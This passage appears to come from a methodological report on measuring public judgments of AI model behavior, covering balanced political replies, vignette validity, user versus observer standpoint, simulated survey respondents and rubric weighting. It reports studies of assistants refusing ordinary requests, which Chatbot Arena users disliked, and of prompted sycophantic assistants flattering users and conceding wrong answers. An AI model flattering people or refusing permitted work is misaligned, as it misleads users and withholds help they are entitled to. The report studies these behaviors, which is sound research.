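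To test this definition, Stray and colleagues took 200 questions about 20 American political issues from Reddit posts. The questions ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. Five AI models answered each one in their usual way. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote a reply for each side and a balanced reply with a short paragraph from each side and a sentence acknowledging the trade-offs.

Each of the 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and judged one reply on each. Stray and colleagues converted participants' agreement with "I approve of this AI response" to a score from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree). These are some of the average scores over the 20 issues.

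| Reply | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced reply met the definition of neutrality on 60 percent of issues, and no other type of reply did so on more than 15 percent. Each side's approval of the balanced reply was only about 0.06 lower than its approval of a reply that argued its own case. The drop was much larger on some issues, at 26 percent among opponents of legal abortion and 14 percent among supporters of moving police funding to social services. One participant objected to a balanced reply on school vouchers because they thought the issue didn't have two sides.

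If the two sides were equally large, the balanced reply would also have the highest average rating. But if 90 percent of the public were on the liberal side, the liberal reply would average 0.72 and the balanced one 0.69. A developer who went by the average would then choose the liberal reply, even though conservatives rate it at 0.47 and the balanced reply would still be the neutral one.

Because "agree" counts as 0.75 and the midpoint as 0.5, a score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68 percent approved. The balanced replies also had a fixed, short format that the default replies lacked, and some participants praised their brevity. To separate the effect of balance from that of format, a researcher would have to compare balanced and one-sided replies of the same length. The mix of questions also affects the scores, because replies to partisan questions earned lower approval and each issue had eight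 partisan questions for every two neutral ones.

Balanced approval can also greatly reduce one side's approval to raise the other's slightly. If one reply scores 0.62 with both sides and another scores 0.61 with one and 0.90 with the other, both replies are on the frontier, and the rule picks the first, which scores 0.01 higher with one side and 0.28 lower with the other. Stray and colleagues allow for other measures of balance, and a developer could require a minimum score from each group and then maximize the average.

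Someone also has to decide which groups count. Stray and colleagues divided people by their position on each issue, because views on matters such as labor unions and the death penalty often didn't follow the usual liberal–conservative divide. For the address request, a researcher could ask people beforehand whether assistants should generally help find strangers, then compare how the two sides rate the replies. The researcher could instead compare people whom a stranger has tracked down with people who have never been tracked down. Giving every group an equal say is easier to justify when groups disagree about values than when one group wants help harming someone.

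### Three answers about one warning

In the four-reply example, a developer who has settled on full help still has to decide whether to add a warning. The right choice depends on what the developer wants to know, and sometimes on how large the groups are. The answers below use each group's chance of choosing a reply as a proxy for its approval.

| Question | Summary | If 60 percent mildly prefer no warning | If 80 percent do |
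|---|---|---|---|
| Which reply has more support overall? | Average support, or the AMCE | Warning | No warning |
| Which reply do most people prefer? | Majority in a direct comparison | No warning | No warning |
| Which reply is more acceptable to each group? | Balanced approval | Warning | Warning |

Developers can use overall support to choose between whole models that differ in many ways. To decide on a single line in a rubric, they can use the majority view if the minority can live with the result. When the same assistant has to serve groups that strongly disagree, developers should look at each group's approval separately.

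A researcher can get all three answers from one survey by first asking every respondent how they feel about warnings in general, then having them rate the full reply with and without a warning. The researcher can then report the average change in ratings, the percentage who prefer each version, and how much people with each attitude toward warnings approve of both versions.

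## Can written cases and simulated respondents stand in for real ones?

Nearly all the verdicts discussed so far came from people who read about a case instead of living through it. Some researchers now have a language model answer in place of people. Both substitutions save time and money, but either can change the result.

### Swiss ballots and Belgian mice

Some Swiss municipalities used to hold referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual foreign residents. Voters received an official description of each applicant beforehand, so the results show which characteristics won or lost votes. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared these effects with those of the same characteristics in surveys about hypothetical applicants.

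Hainmueller and colleagues found that the surveys came close to matching the real votes. The best design, a paired conjoint experiment in which respondents saw two applicants side by side, produced estimates within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. The surveys took place years after the votes, so the comparison assumes that attitudes had not changed much, but a change would more likely have weakened the match than produced it.

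*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) reports a less encouraging result from an experiment at Ghent University. The researchers brought 192 students one at a time into a room with two cages wired to an electroshock machine. One cage held five mice and the other one. The experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse actually received a shock. Another 83 students only read about this situation and said what they would do.

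Of the students who faced the cages, 16 percent did not press the button, while 34 percent of those who only read about them said they would not press it. On average, the students in the lab put the chance that no shock would come at 55 percent. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and excluding the strongest skeptics did not change the results.

All the students had also rated ten hypothetical dilemmas in which sacrificing one person saves several, the kind that critics of the Moral Machine call contrived. Students who approved more of these sacrifices were more likely to say they would press the button (odds ratio 2.14), but they weren't clearly more likely to press it in the lab (1.35, p = 0.41). Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas are of little use for predicting behavior, although the ratings did predict how much doubt and discomfort students felt about the real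 choice.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks. The reported statistics imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice's odds ratio. That range includes 2.14, the odds ratio for the hypothetical choice, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. Only about 30 students left the button alone, so the researchers had few such choices to predict. The lab students had also rated the dilemmas a week or two earlier, while the others answered the mouse question right after rating them and may have tried to be consistent.

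*Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (Bostyn and Roets, 2019), a reply to critics, reports that the lab study had at least a 97 percent chance of detecting an association as strong as 2.14. That figure is hard to reconcile with such a wide interval. The gap between 16 and 34 percent is better supported (p = 0.017).

Both studies can be right, because they measured different things. Suppose 90 percent of survey respondents would have an assistant help when the possible harm is slight, and 50 percent when it is severe. If the figures in real encounters were 75 and 35, the survey would overstate support by 15 points but correctly show that severity lowers it by 40. A survey could also get both percentages right and still be wrong about which people would approve. Hainmueller and colleagues tested the effects of features, while Bostyn and colleagues tested the overall level and how well individuals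 could be predicted, without varying any feature such as the number of mice.

The two surveys also differed in how closely they resembled the real choice. Swiss voters read a description and filled in a ballot, which is much like answering a survey. Reading about mice is very different from having 20 seconds to decide which of them to hurt. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* adds a theoretical reason to expect such differences: intentions should predict behavior less well when people face high personal risk or have little control.

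A vignette is a better substitute for an observer's experience than for a user's. Reading another person's conversation with an assistant is much the same whether the conversation is real or invented, but imagining a refusal is different from urgently needing an answer and being refused.

### The user and the observer

*Standpoint* is whether a respondent judges as the user who made the request or as an outside observer. A user who was refused knows what they wanted and that they didn't get it, while an observer doesn't need the answer and may think first of the person it could harm.

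On Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing AI models, users type a request, read replies from two models and choose the better one. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analyzed almost 50,000 of these comparisons. He trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labeled replies to separate ethical refusals from technical ones, in which a model lacked the ability or information to answer.

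| Type of reply | Comparisons won (percent) | Won against an ordinary reply (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reply | 36 | – |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 13 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 4 |

Ordinary replies won fewer than half their comparisons because users can also declare a tie. Ethical refusals did better when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what the user had asked.

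These figures are good evidence that users dislike refusals, but much weaker evidence that the refusals were wrong, because the people whom an answer might have harmed had no vote. The gap between ethical and technical refusals is hard to interpret because requests that prompt ethical objections differ from requests for live data, and the models that refuse most often may be worse in other ways.

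Users can also prefer a less reliable assistant. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of an assistant by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, different instructions. The objective version put accuracy ahead of agreement, two sycophantic versions flattered and agreed with users to different degrees, and the baseline had no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9 percent of the time, the baseline 59.6 percent, and the more sycophantic version 8.7 percent.

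Two hundred people then discussed three policy questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, with one of these assistants. Another 198 used one for feedback on emails they had written. Participants rated the objective assistant as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. Yet people in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's survey named truthfulness more often than any other value.

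These participants could not have known, however, that the assistant they chose was worse at resisting false claims. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions, while the participants discussed matters of opinion and wrote emails, so they could tell only that the objective version disagreed with them. An observer who saw both sets of results might well prefer the objective version. The final emails were also about equally good whichever assistant people had used, so these users saw no benefit from the objective version's independence.

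### Randomizing standpoint

Comparing Chatbot Arena users with readers of an unrelated vignette would not isolate the effect of standpoint, because the requests and the people would also differ. A researcher needs to use the same conversation and randomly assign people to judge it as the user or as a reader.

Suppose participants earn a bonus for finding a fictitious person's address in an invented directory, with an assistant's help. They learn that the person left a wallet on a bus. The software randomizes whether the assistant gives the address or refuses, and whether the directory entry notes that the person has received threats. Chance also assigns each participant to one of three groups:

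- Live users talk to the assistant themselves.
- Imagined users read the transcript of a live user's conversation and judge it as if they had sent the messages.
- Observers read the same transcript and learn that someone else sent the messages.

Everyone then rates how appropriate the last reply was, from 1 to 7. They rate their satisfaction on a separate scale, so the researcher can see whether live users distinguish the two. The average appropriateness ratings might be as follows.

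| Group | Address given | Refusal | Penalty for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live users | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Imagined users | 5.9 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| Observers | 5.2 | 4.4 | 0.8 |

In this example, taking the user's side in a written vignette adds 1.2 points to the penalty for refusing, and actually being refused and losing the bonus adds another 0.8. A study with only live users and observers would measure the total of 2.0 points but couldn't show how much of it a better-written vignette might capture.

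With 600 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.8, the standard error for the difference between two groups' penalties is 1.8 × √(4/300), or about 0.21, so the experiment would reliably detect differences of about 0.6 points. To learn whether observers also give more weight to the threats than users do, the researcher has to compare eight sets of ratings instead of four. Detecting a 0.6-point difference in that comparison would take about 2,400 people per group.

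The live version limits which requests researchers can test, since they cannot let participants obtain a real stranger's address or instructions for a weapon. For those requests, researchers can only compare people who imagine being the user with observers. People who imagine being the user may not stay in the role, so it would be useful to ask them how much they wanted the answer.

Developers who want to know whether people will keep using an assistant should ask users. If they are deciding when the assistant should refuse, they also need to ask observers, including some who could be harmed by the answer. A grader that scores a transcript against a rubric judges it as an observer, so if its scores differ from users' ratings, the cause may be the difference in perspective rather than a fault in the rubric.

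### Why researchers simulate respondents

To simulate a respondent, a researcher gives a language model a description of a person, such as a 34-year-old Republican who owns a home. The model then reads the vignette and answers as that person might.

Simulated respondents could make vignette studies larger, faster and cheaper. Tran and colleagues' survey about sharing ChatGPT conversations had more possible combinations of features than its respondents could cover. A model could judge them all overnight, then judge them again the next day with different wording. Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, add that recruiting experts and other hard-to-reach groups is especially slow and expensive. They built "customer digital twins" from Reddit users' posts and had the twins choose between products. They report that the twins predicted the actual users' preferences with 87.73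 percent accuracy.

That figure is encouraging for product research, where someone's past reviews may reveal what they like. It is less relevant to verdicts on AI behavior, because few people have written much about when an assistant should refuse. Predicting choices accurately also doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate of a feature's effect.

### Direction, size and subgroups

In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) tested simulated respondents on six published conjoint studies containing 13 experiments. One of the studies was Ono and Burden's on women candidates. Each simulated respondent had the demographic traits of a real one and saw the same profiles. The researchers repeated the test with five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

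All five models passed a test of whether they chose each level of each feature about as often as people did, but coin flips would probably have passed too. Suppose 60 percent of the profiles that people choose have one level of a feature and 40 percent have the other, a large effect of 20 points. Coin flips would give 50 percent each. On Hung and colleagues' distance measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the two splits are only 0.07 apart, and the limit for passing was 0.3.

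The effects are more informative. The models usually got the direction of the effect right for at least 70 percent of the feature levels, or close to it. Chance would give 50 percent, but 70 percent accuracy still means getting the direction wrong for three levels in ten.

The models did worse at predicting the size of effects. Hung and colleagues set the limit for an acceptable typical error at 5 percentage points, because a review of well-known conjoint experiments had found a median effect of that size. An error that large makes it hard to tell which features matter most. The simulations' errors often exceeded the limit, while the best Swiss survey had missed real votes by an average of 2 points. The models also did worse on interactions and differences between subgroups, and no model met the standard for predicting individual choices in any experiment.

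Switching models often changed the estimates by more than sampling error would, so a researcher could reach a different conclusion by picking a different model. The models' training data may also have included the published findings, which would make the models look better than they would on a new question. But Hung and colleagues deliberately used affordable models, and newer ones might do better.

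A close match on average can hide large errors in subgroups. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared eight small open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 843 Americans who judged a proposal for affordable housing. Moving the project from 2 miles away to an eighth of a mile away lowered people's support by 0.465 points on a four-point scale. The drop was 0.285 points larger among homeowners than among renters.

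Only one model, Qwen 2.5 14B, matched that difference within the margin the researchers had set. It did so partly because its errors in two party groups canceled out.

| Extra drop in support among owners | People | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 |

A planner who relied on the simulation would have thought that Republican owners and renters reacted almost alike. The other models had more obvious problems. Support increased in Mistral 7B's responses when the project was closer, and in Llama 3.1 8B's responses it dropped more among renters than among owners. Qwen's estimate also shifted by 0.367 points depending on whether the near or the far project came first, while the human estimate barely changed.

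### Too much agreement

The simulated respondents also agreed with one another too much. In the typical subgroup, Qwen's answers had about a tenth of the variance of people's answers, and three other models showed no variation in at least half the comparisons. Standard errors calculated from such data will be too small, since a tenth of the variance gives about a third of the standard error. Running more simulations only measures the model's own tendencies more precisely.

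If simulated respondents disagree less than real people do, the estimated average effect can have the wrong sign. In the earlier example of replies with and without a warning, the warning had an AMCE of +5 points even though most people mildly preferred replies without it. A model that always answered like a member of that majority would match what most people prefer but produce an AMCE of −25 points.

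Giving a model more detail about each person makes its simulated answers slightly more accurate. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested nine models on the answers of 1,000 people from five privacy studies, including the ChatGPT survey by Tran and colleagues. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 40.4 percent of answers when given information about a person's experience of AI and attitudes to privacy, up from 36.3 percent with no information about the person. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to simulate.

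These models were newer than the ones Hung and colleagues tested, but larger models and more reasoning made little difference. People's stated attitudes often predicted their answers less well than their experience with AI did.

People don't always give the same answer when they face the same question twice, so a score of 40 percent is better than it sounds. But the score is a poor measure of the effects of features. On Tran and colleagues' 100-point scale, a model's answer counted as a match if it was within 15 points of the person's own. Leaving users uninformed lowered ratings by only 4.2 points, so a model could ignore consent and still match many people. Another model could get the average effect of consent right while matching few individuals.

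Models may be better at identifying which cases people find hard. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) asked 1,854 people which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, judged the same pairs. When both posts contained the same slur, people took 31 percent longer to decide, and the models wrote 51 to 306 percent more reasoning.

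When averaged by type of language, the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning were closely correlated (0.85 to 0.93), but for single decisions the correlation was only 0.15 to 0.19. Davidson compared effort, not how much each feature of a post counted toward the verdict, so a person and a model could both spend a long time on the same pair and then choose differently. He does cite an earlier study in which people and models used the features of posts in similar ways.

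### One model family in three jobs

Simulation is especially risky when models from one family write the vignettes, answer as the public and grade the replies by the rubric, because their shared errors can look like agreement.

Suppose that learning a user is 15 years old lowers real people's ratings of a helpful answer by 15 points on a 100-point scale, but lowers the grader's score by only 5, because models in its family give little weight to age. If simulated respondents from the same model family also lower their ratings by 5, the developer will see a match and leave the rubric unchanged, even though the grader gives age a third of the weight that people do.

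If the same model family writes the vignettes and simulates the respondents, the vignettes may convey age through a hint that the simulated respondents detect but people miss, or they may omit a consideration that people care about. Developers also train their assistants to follow their specifications, so the simulated respondents' verdicts may reflect the developer's policy rather than the public's views.

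Human checks can expose such errors. Zheng and colleagues, for example, discarded most of the queries they tested because of paid readers' answers. Naveed and Fain used one OpenAI model as the assistant and another to grade the emails, and they hid from the grader which version of the assistant each writer had used. Only their result on writing quality depends on the grader, because real people rated respect and satisfaction.

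Using a different company's model for each job would reveal some shared errors, and it costs little. But models from different companies can still make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. The developer therefore needs verdicts from real people to check whether the rubric matches the public's judgments.

### Rehearsing a survey

On this evidence, simulation is useful for preparing a survey but a poor replacement for one. A researcher can run a draft through several models before paying respondents. Strange answers may point to contradictory facts in a vignette, an option with no drawbacks, or a mistake in the analysis code. Hung and colleagues suggest using simulations for such pilot runs and to find published results worth re-examining.

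Models can also help a researcher decide how to spend a limited budget. The researcher can collect model verdicts on thousands of combinations of features, then ask people about the ones where the models' verdicts differ, their reasoning is unusually long, or they depart from the rubric. But a researcher shouldn't drop a feature just because it doesn't affect the models' verdicts, since it may affect people's. It is also wise to include some random combinations, because the models may all give the same wrong verdict.

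Simulated answers can make a human survey more precise if the researcher uses the human answers to correct them. The researcher simulates a very large number of respondents, measures how far off the simulation was for the people who took part, and adjusts the overall estimate accordingly. The gain depends on the correlation r between a person's answer and the simulated one. At best, the average from n people is as precise as one from n/(1 − r²) people without the simulation. A survey of 1,000 people could therefore be about as precise as one of 1,100 if the correlation is 0.3, or almost 2,000 if it is 0.7.

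## When does a rubric weigh features as respondents do?

A researcher can test whether a rubric weighs features as the public does by having people judge a set of randomized vignettes and having a grader apply the rubric to the same set. The researcher then compares how much each feature changes people's verdicts with how much it changes the grader's.

### Running the comparison

The assistant's action has to stay the same in every vignette. If a model writes a new reply for each case, the reply may be gentler for a 15-year-old than for an adult, and people may react to the tone instead of the age. For the address request, the researcher can write one reply that explains how to search public records and one that declines, and use both word for word throughout.

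Respondents read the vignette and both replies, then say whether the assistant should help or refuse. The grader scores both replies, and the rubric's verdict is refusal when the reply that declines scores higher. Because both verdicts are either help or refuse, the researcher can compare them directly. If respondents used a seven-point scale and the grader a ten-point one, the researcher would first have to decide how to convert one scale to the other.

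The grader also has to read the same text as the respondents. If respondents read that the user wants a confrontation, while the grader's version describes the user as "malicious", the rubric will seem to give intent more weight than it would in a real conversation.

A single regression can then estimate both sets of effects:

R = a + Σₖ bₖxₖ + g(c + Σₖ dₖxₖ)

R is 1 if the verdict is refusal and 0 if it is help. xₖ is 1 when feature k is present, and g is 1 for the grader's verdicts and 0 for the respondents'. bₖ is the effect of feature k on respondents' verdicts, and dₖ is how much larger that effect is on the grader's verdicts under the rubric. The researcher tests whether each dₖ differs from zero, allowing for the choice of both requests and people. With 40 base requests, if this difference varies between requests with a standard deviation of 0.30, the standard error from the requests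 alone is 0.30/√40, or about 0.047.

Where a gap is large, the researcher reads the minimal pairs behind it to see which line of the rubric is responsible.

The rubric's writers must not see the test cases beforehand. Otherwise they can write a line for each one, and a good match shows only that they remembered them. The researcher should hold back whole requests rather than a few random vignettes, because a writer who has seen seven versions of the address request can guess how people will judge the eighth. Once the writers have read the minimal pairs and revised the rubric, those requests are no longer a fair test either. A researcher with 60 requests could use 20 for writing the rubric, 20 for finding its faults and 20 for checking the revision.

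### Six matches out of eight

This example applies the procedure to the address request, using new invented numbers. The chance that a respondent endorses refusal is 0.10 in case 1. A malicious purpose (the confrontation) adds 0.30, severe harm adds 0.20, and a requester who is a minor adds 0.15, with no interactions. Under the rubric, the assistant should refuse if the harm is severe and the requester is either malicious or a minor.

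| Case | Stated intent | Worst likely result | Age | Respondents who endorse refusal (percent) | Verdict under the rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return lost property | Unwelcome visit | 35 | 10 | Help |
| 2 | Return lost property | Unwelcome visit | 15 | 25 | Help |
| 3 | Return lost property | Physical danger | 35 | 30 | Help |
| 4 | Return lost property | Physical danger | 15 | 45 | Refuse |
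| 5 | Confrontation | Unwelcome visit | 35 | 40 | Help |
| 6 | Confrontation | Unwelcome visit | 15 | 55 | Help |
| 7 | Confrontation | Physical danger | 35 | 60 | Refuse |
| 8 | Confrontation | Physical danger | 15 | 75 | Refuse |

The rubric matches the majority in every case except 4 and 6, where the public is closely divided. A developer who checked only the verdicts might be satisfied with the rubric.

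The rubric matches respondents much less well on the effects of the features. Under the rubric, the assistant refuses in three of the four severe cases and none of the others, so severity has an effect of 0.75. It refuses in two of the four malicious cases and one of the four kind ones, so intent has an effect of 0.25, as does age. Intent has the largest effect on respondents' verdicts, at 0.30, but a much smaller effect than severity under the rubric.

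In each of the four minimal pairs that differ only in intent, a malicious purpose raises support for refusal by 30 points. Under the rubric, it changes the verdict in only one pair, cases 3 and 7. When the worst likely result is an unwelcome visit, the user's purpose makes no difference, because the rule requires severe harm for any refusal.

The writers could swap the two features, so that the assistant refuses if the requester is malicious and either the harm is severe or the requester is a minor. This rule matches the majority in all eight cases. Its effects are 0.75 for intent and 0.25 each for severity and age, so intent now has the largest effect, as it does for respondents.

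The effect of intent is still two and a half times as large under the revised rule as among respondents. This isn't a fault in the rule, because intent moves respondents by only 30 points when they disagree with one another, and a rule that gives one answer per case can't reproduce that disagreement. The researcher should therefore compare the signs of the effects first, then their order, then their ratios, and finally their sizes. The revised rule matches respondents on signs and order but does less well on ratios. Severity counts a third as much as intent under the rule, compared with two-thirds as much among respondents. A rubric that gives scores instead of a yes or no could match respondents more closely.

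The comparison also depends on the profile distribution. Suppose that only 5 percent of real requesters are malicious and 10 percent are minors, independently of each other. Under the original rubric, severity matters only when at least one of these is true, so its effect falls from 0.75 to

1 − 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.145

The respondents' effect is still 0.20, because severity adds the same amount in every case. The rubric that seemed to give severity almost four times too much weight now seems to give it slightly too little, although its wording hasn't changed. If half the requests could still cause severe harm, the effect of intent under the same rubric would rise to 0.45, making it larger than the effect of severity. The researcher should use one distribution to calculate both sets of effects and publish the results for each combination as well as the averages.

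### Unsteady people and a steady grader

People don't always give the same verdict twice, and their slips make every feature look less important than it is to them. In the simplest model, each person has a settled verdict on a case but reports the opposite with probability e, whichever verdict it is. Two reports agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a repeat is

r = (1 − e)² + e²

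If people repeat their own verdict 82 percent of the time, e is 0.10. When the true chance of endorsing refusal is p, the chance that a respondent reports it is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Every effect is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2e, which is 0.8 here, so dividing by 0.8 restores its original size. A grader that always gives the same answer to the same case has no such errors, so its effects need no correction.

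| Feature | Respondents, as measured | Respondents, corrected | Original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious intent | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| Severe harm | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Requester is a minor | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The correction changes which of the smaller gaps could be due to chance. The standard error is about 0.047. The gap for age falls from 0.10, roughly two standard errors, to 0.06, which could easily be due to chance. The gap for intent rises from 0.05, which could also be due to chance, to 0.125. The order and ratios of the respondents' effects stay the same. The majority verdicts don't change either, since a probability of exactly one half stays at one half. The rubric's excessive weight on severity would still be visible after any correction of this kind.

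To estimate the repeat rate, the researcher shows each person one or two vignettes again, long enough after the first showing that they don't remember their answer. A thousand repeats are enough to estimate the factor of 0.8 to within about 0.03.

The model's weak point is its assumption that every change of answer is an error. Suppose instead that 36 percent of verdicts come from people who have no preference in that case and pick at random, and the rest never vary. The repeat rate is again 82 percent (64 plus half of 36). But those people have no settled verdict to recover, so the measured effects are correct as they stand.

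In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) showed American adults ten dilemmas about an AI assistant, each one twice with the two options in opposite order. On average, people made the same choice both times in 79.3 percent of the dilemmas. They took 9 seconds longer when their two choices differed, and dilemmas that took longer also had more switching (a correlation of 0.84). Mitic and colleagues conclude that switching reflects indifference rather than noise.

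Slow answers are evidence against carelessness, but they aren't conclusive, because people also make more mistakes on hard questions, and someone who tends to pick whichever option comes first will switch too. The effects in such a survey would need to rise by about 30 percent if the error model is right, and not at all if indifference explains all the switching. A researcher can report both figures, and any conclusion that holds for only one of them is doubtful.

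Errors can also affect one feature more than the others. Someone who overlooks the requester's age will give the same verdict for a 15-year-old and a 35-year-old, which weakens the measured effect of age but not that of intent. Even the ratios are then wrong, and the researcher needs the comprehension questions described earlier.

The grader's consistency also needs checking, especially if the grader is a language model. Mitic and colleagues gave the same dilemmas to 27 models and excluded four from their main comparison because those models chose the same option in both orders less than 70 percent of the time. Even a perfectly consistent grader may be misreading the rubric.

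### One story for each pair of values

Each of the ten dilemmas in that survey set a different pair of values against each other, drawn from safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity. Mitic and colleagues recruited 1,789 people, with at least 100 in each of five political groups, and analyzed the answers of 1,649. They counted how often each value won, leaving out the dilemmas on which a person switched. Safety was the top value for 32.6 percent of people, honesty for 22.6, autonomy for 19.2, helpfulness for 18.1 and equity for 7.6.

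None of the 23 retained models had autonomy or helpfulness as its top value. By this measure, 37 percent of participants had a top value that no model shared.

In the dilemma between helpfulness and autonomy, a user with little savings has had a bad day at work and asks for a letter resigning immediately. The researchers' helpful option is to go through the user's finances and the job market before writing anything, and their autonomy option is to write the letter as requested. People who choose the letter may care about autonomy, but they may also find a lecture on savings annoying or think that writing the letter is more helpful. Because only this one story covers these two values, we can't tell which of these reasons explains their choice.

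The same problem appears in the algebra. Suppose that the share of people who choose value p over value q depends on

vₚ − v_q + sₚq

where the v terms are how much people care about each value and sₚq is whatever is peculiar to the story. Ten dilemmas give ten results. There are four independent differences among the five values and ten story terms, so there are 14 unknowns. The researcher can solve for the values only by assuming something about the stories, for example that their peculiarities are zero. Ten results are enough to check whether a single scale of five values fits them all. If it doesn't, the stories may be to blame or people may weigh a value differently depending on its rival. And if every autonomy option happened to be attractively written, the scale could fit perfectly and still be wrong.

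As with minimal pairs, the solution is to write several stories for each pair of values. Nine per pair would make 90 stories, but each person would still need to judge only ten. For the models, Mitic and colleagues used 20 paraphrases of each dilemma. Paraphrases guard against odd wording, but every paraphrase of a dilemma tells the same story, such as that of a user with little savings who wants to resign.

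Small changes to the dilemmas could substantially alter the headline percentages. Among people whose top value was safety, safety led the second-ranked value by an average of 0.079 of the total. That is less than the value of one dilemma out of ten, which is at least 0.1.

The shares are also awkward to read as weights because they have a ceiling. Each value appears in only four dilemmas, so its share can't exceed 0.4 unless some of the other dilemmas are dropped for inconsistency. Mitic and colleagues report that no model gives more than half its weight to any value, and that the model most inclined to safety gives it 0.394, which is close to the ceiling.

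Comparisons between people and models on the same dilemma are more reliable, because both judged the same story. In a dilemma about satire, 74 percent of people chose the autonomy option and most models chose the other one. That disagreement is real even if "autonomy" is the wrong name for what divides them. To find out what does, a researcher would have to vary the features of the story, such as whom the satire targets and whether anyone could mistake it for fact.

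### What OpenAI changed after asking people

In the collective alignment study, OpenAI compared public verdicts with its rules and then revised some of the rules. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, about a third of whom lived in the United States. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behavior is a matter of opinion, and ranked four replies to each prompt. One model wrote three of the replies, which were meant to cover different views of the best answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth.

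Agreement between these people and GPT-5 Thinking, the model that applied the Model Spec, averaged 80 percent across many subjects. It was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This shows where the public and the Model Spec disagree, but not which features cause the disagreement, because each prompt had only one set of facts. OpenAI could find out with the same materials by writing several versions of a prompt that differ in the user's purpose or age, keeping the four replies the same, and having people and the model rank the replies for each version. A feature that changes one ranking but not the other has a different weight for people than for the model.

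OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed edits in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in them, drafted changes and kept those that brought its own rankings closer to the crowd's. In the other, a researcher read the participants' rankings and written reasons and drafted changes by hand, and a model then checked whether the reasons supported them. The researcher noticed in one conversation that people would want the assistant to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automated method missed. The automated method works better with large numbers of people. But it has a greater need for testing on separate cases, because the best of many drafts will fit the rankings used to choose it partly by luck.

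The proposals then went to internal review. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consulting firm's summary of the study, gives the wording of one change OpenAI adopted. The Model Spec had allowed general persuasive political content as long as it didn't manipulate a person or group by exploiting their characteristics. The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience on the same condition, and adds that this applies to any topic, politician, party or campaign. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news report, also describes an update to the political guidelines. OpenAI called such changes clarifications when participants wanted behavior that the existing principles already supported.

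According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI declined two other popular proposals for the time being. Many participants wanted to allow political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI cited the danger of targeting individuals on a large scale. A large share supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI had already said it intended to allow this but wanted more research and better safeguards first.

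In this report's terms, OpenAI gives more weight to the audience of a political message than many participants did. However, nobody measured either weight, and OpenAI didn't go back to ask participants about the final proposals. It acknowledges that it may therefore have misread what they wanted.

### Do the numbers in a rubric show what matters?

Many rubrics assign points to each criterion, but the evidence suggests that these points are a poor guide even to what the rubric writers' own profession considers essential. Comparing them with the public's priorities is therefore unlikely to replace an experiment.

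Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, examined 60 rubrics that human experts had written for grading AI systems on professional and computing tasks. For each task, a language model, GPT-5.5, played a panel of five specialists. One panel on emergency cardiac care had a medical director, a paramedic, a cardiologist, a protocol compliance officer and a documentation auditor. Each simulated specialist said whether each criterion was essential. A criterion's score was

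(nₑ − 2.5) / 2.5

where nₑ is the number of "essential" votes, so it runs from −1 (none) to 1 (all five).

In 12 rubrics, every criterion got the same score, so the criteria could not be ranked by score. In the other 48, the rank correlation between a criterion's points and its score averaged 0.195, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was negative in 10 of these, so the less essential criteria tended to be worth more points.

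That is better than assigning points at random, which would make about half of those correlations negative. The rubrics also put 83.5 percent of their points, on average, on criteria that most of the panel called essential. The writers mostly chose the right criteria but were much less successful at ranking them. A response that failed only the essential criterion with the fewest points kept 95 percent of its score on average.

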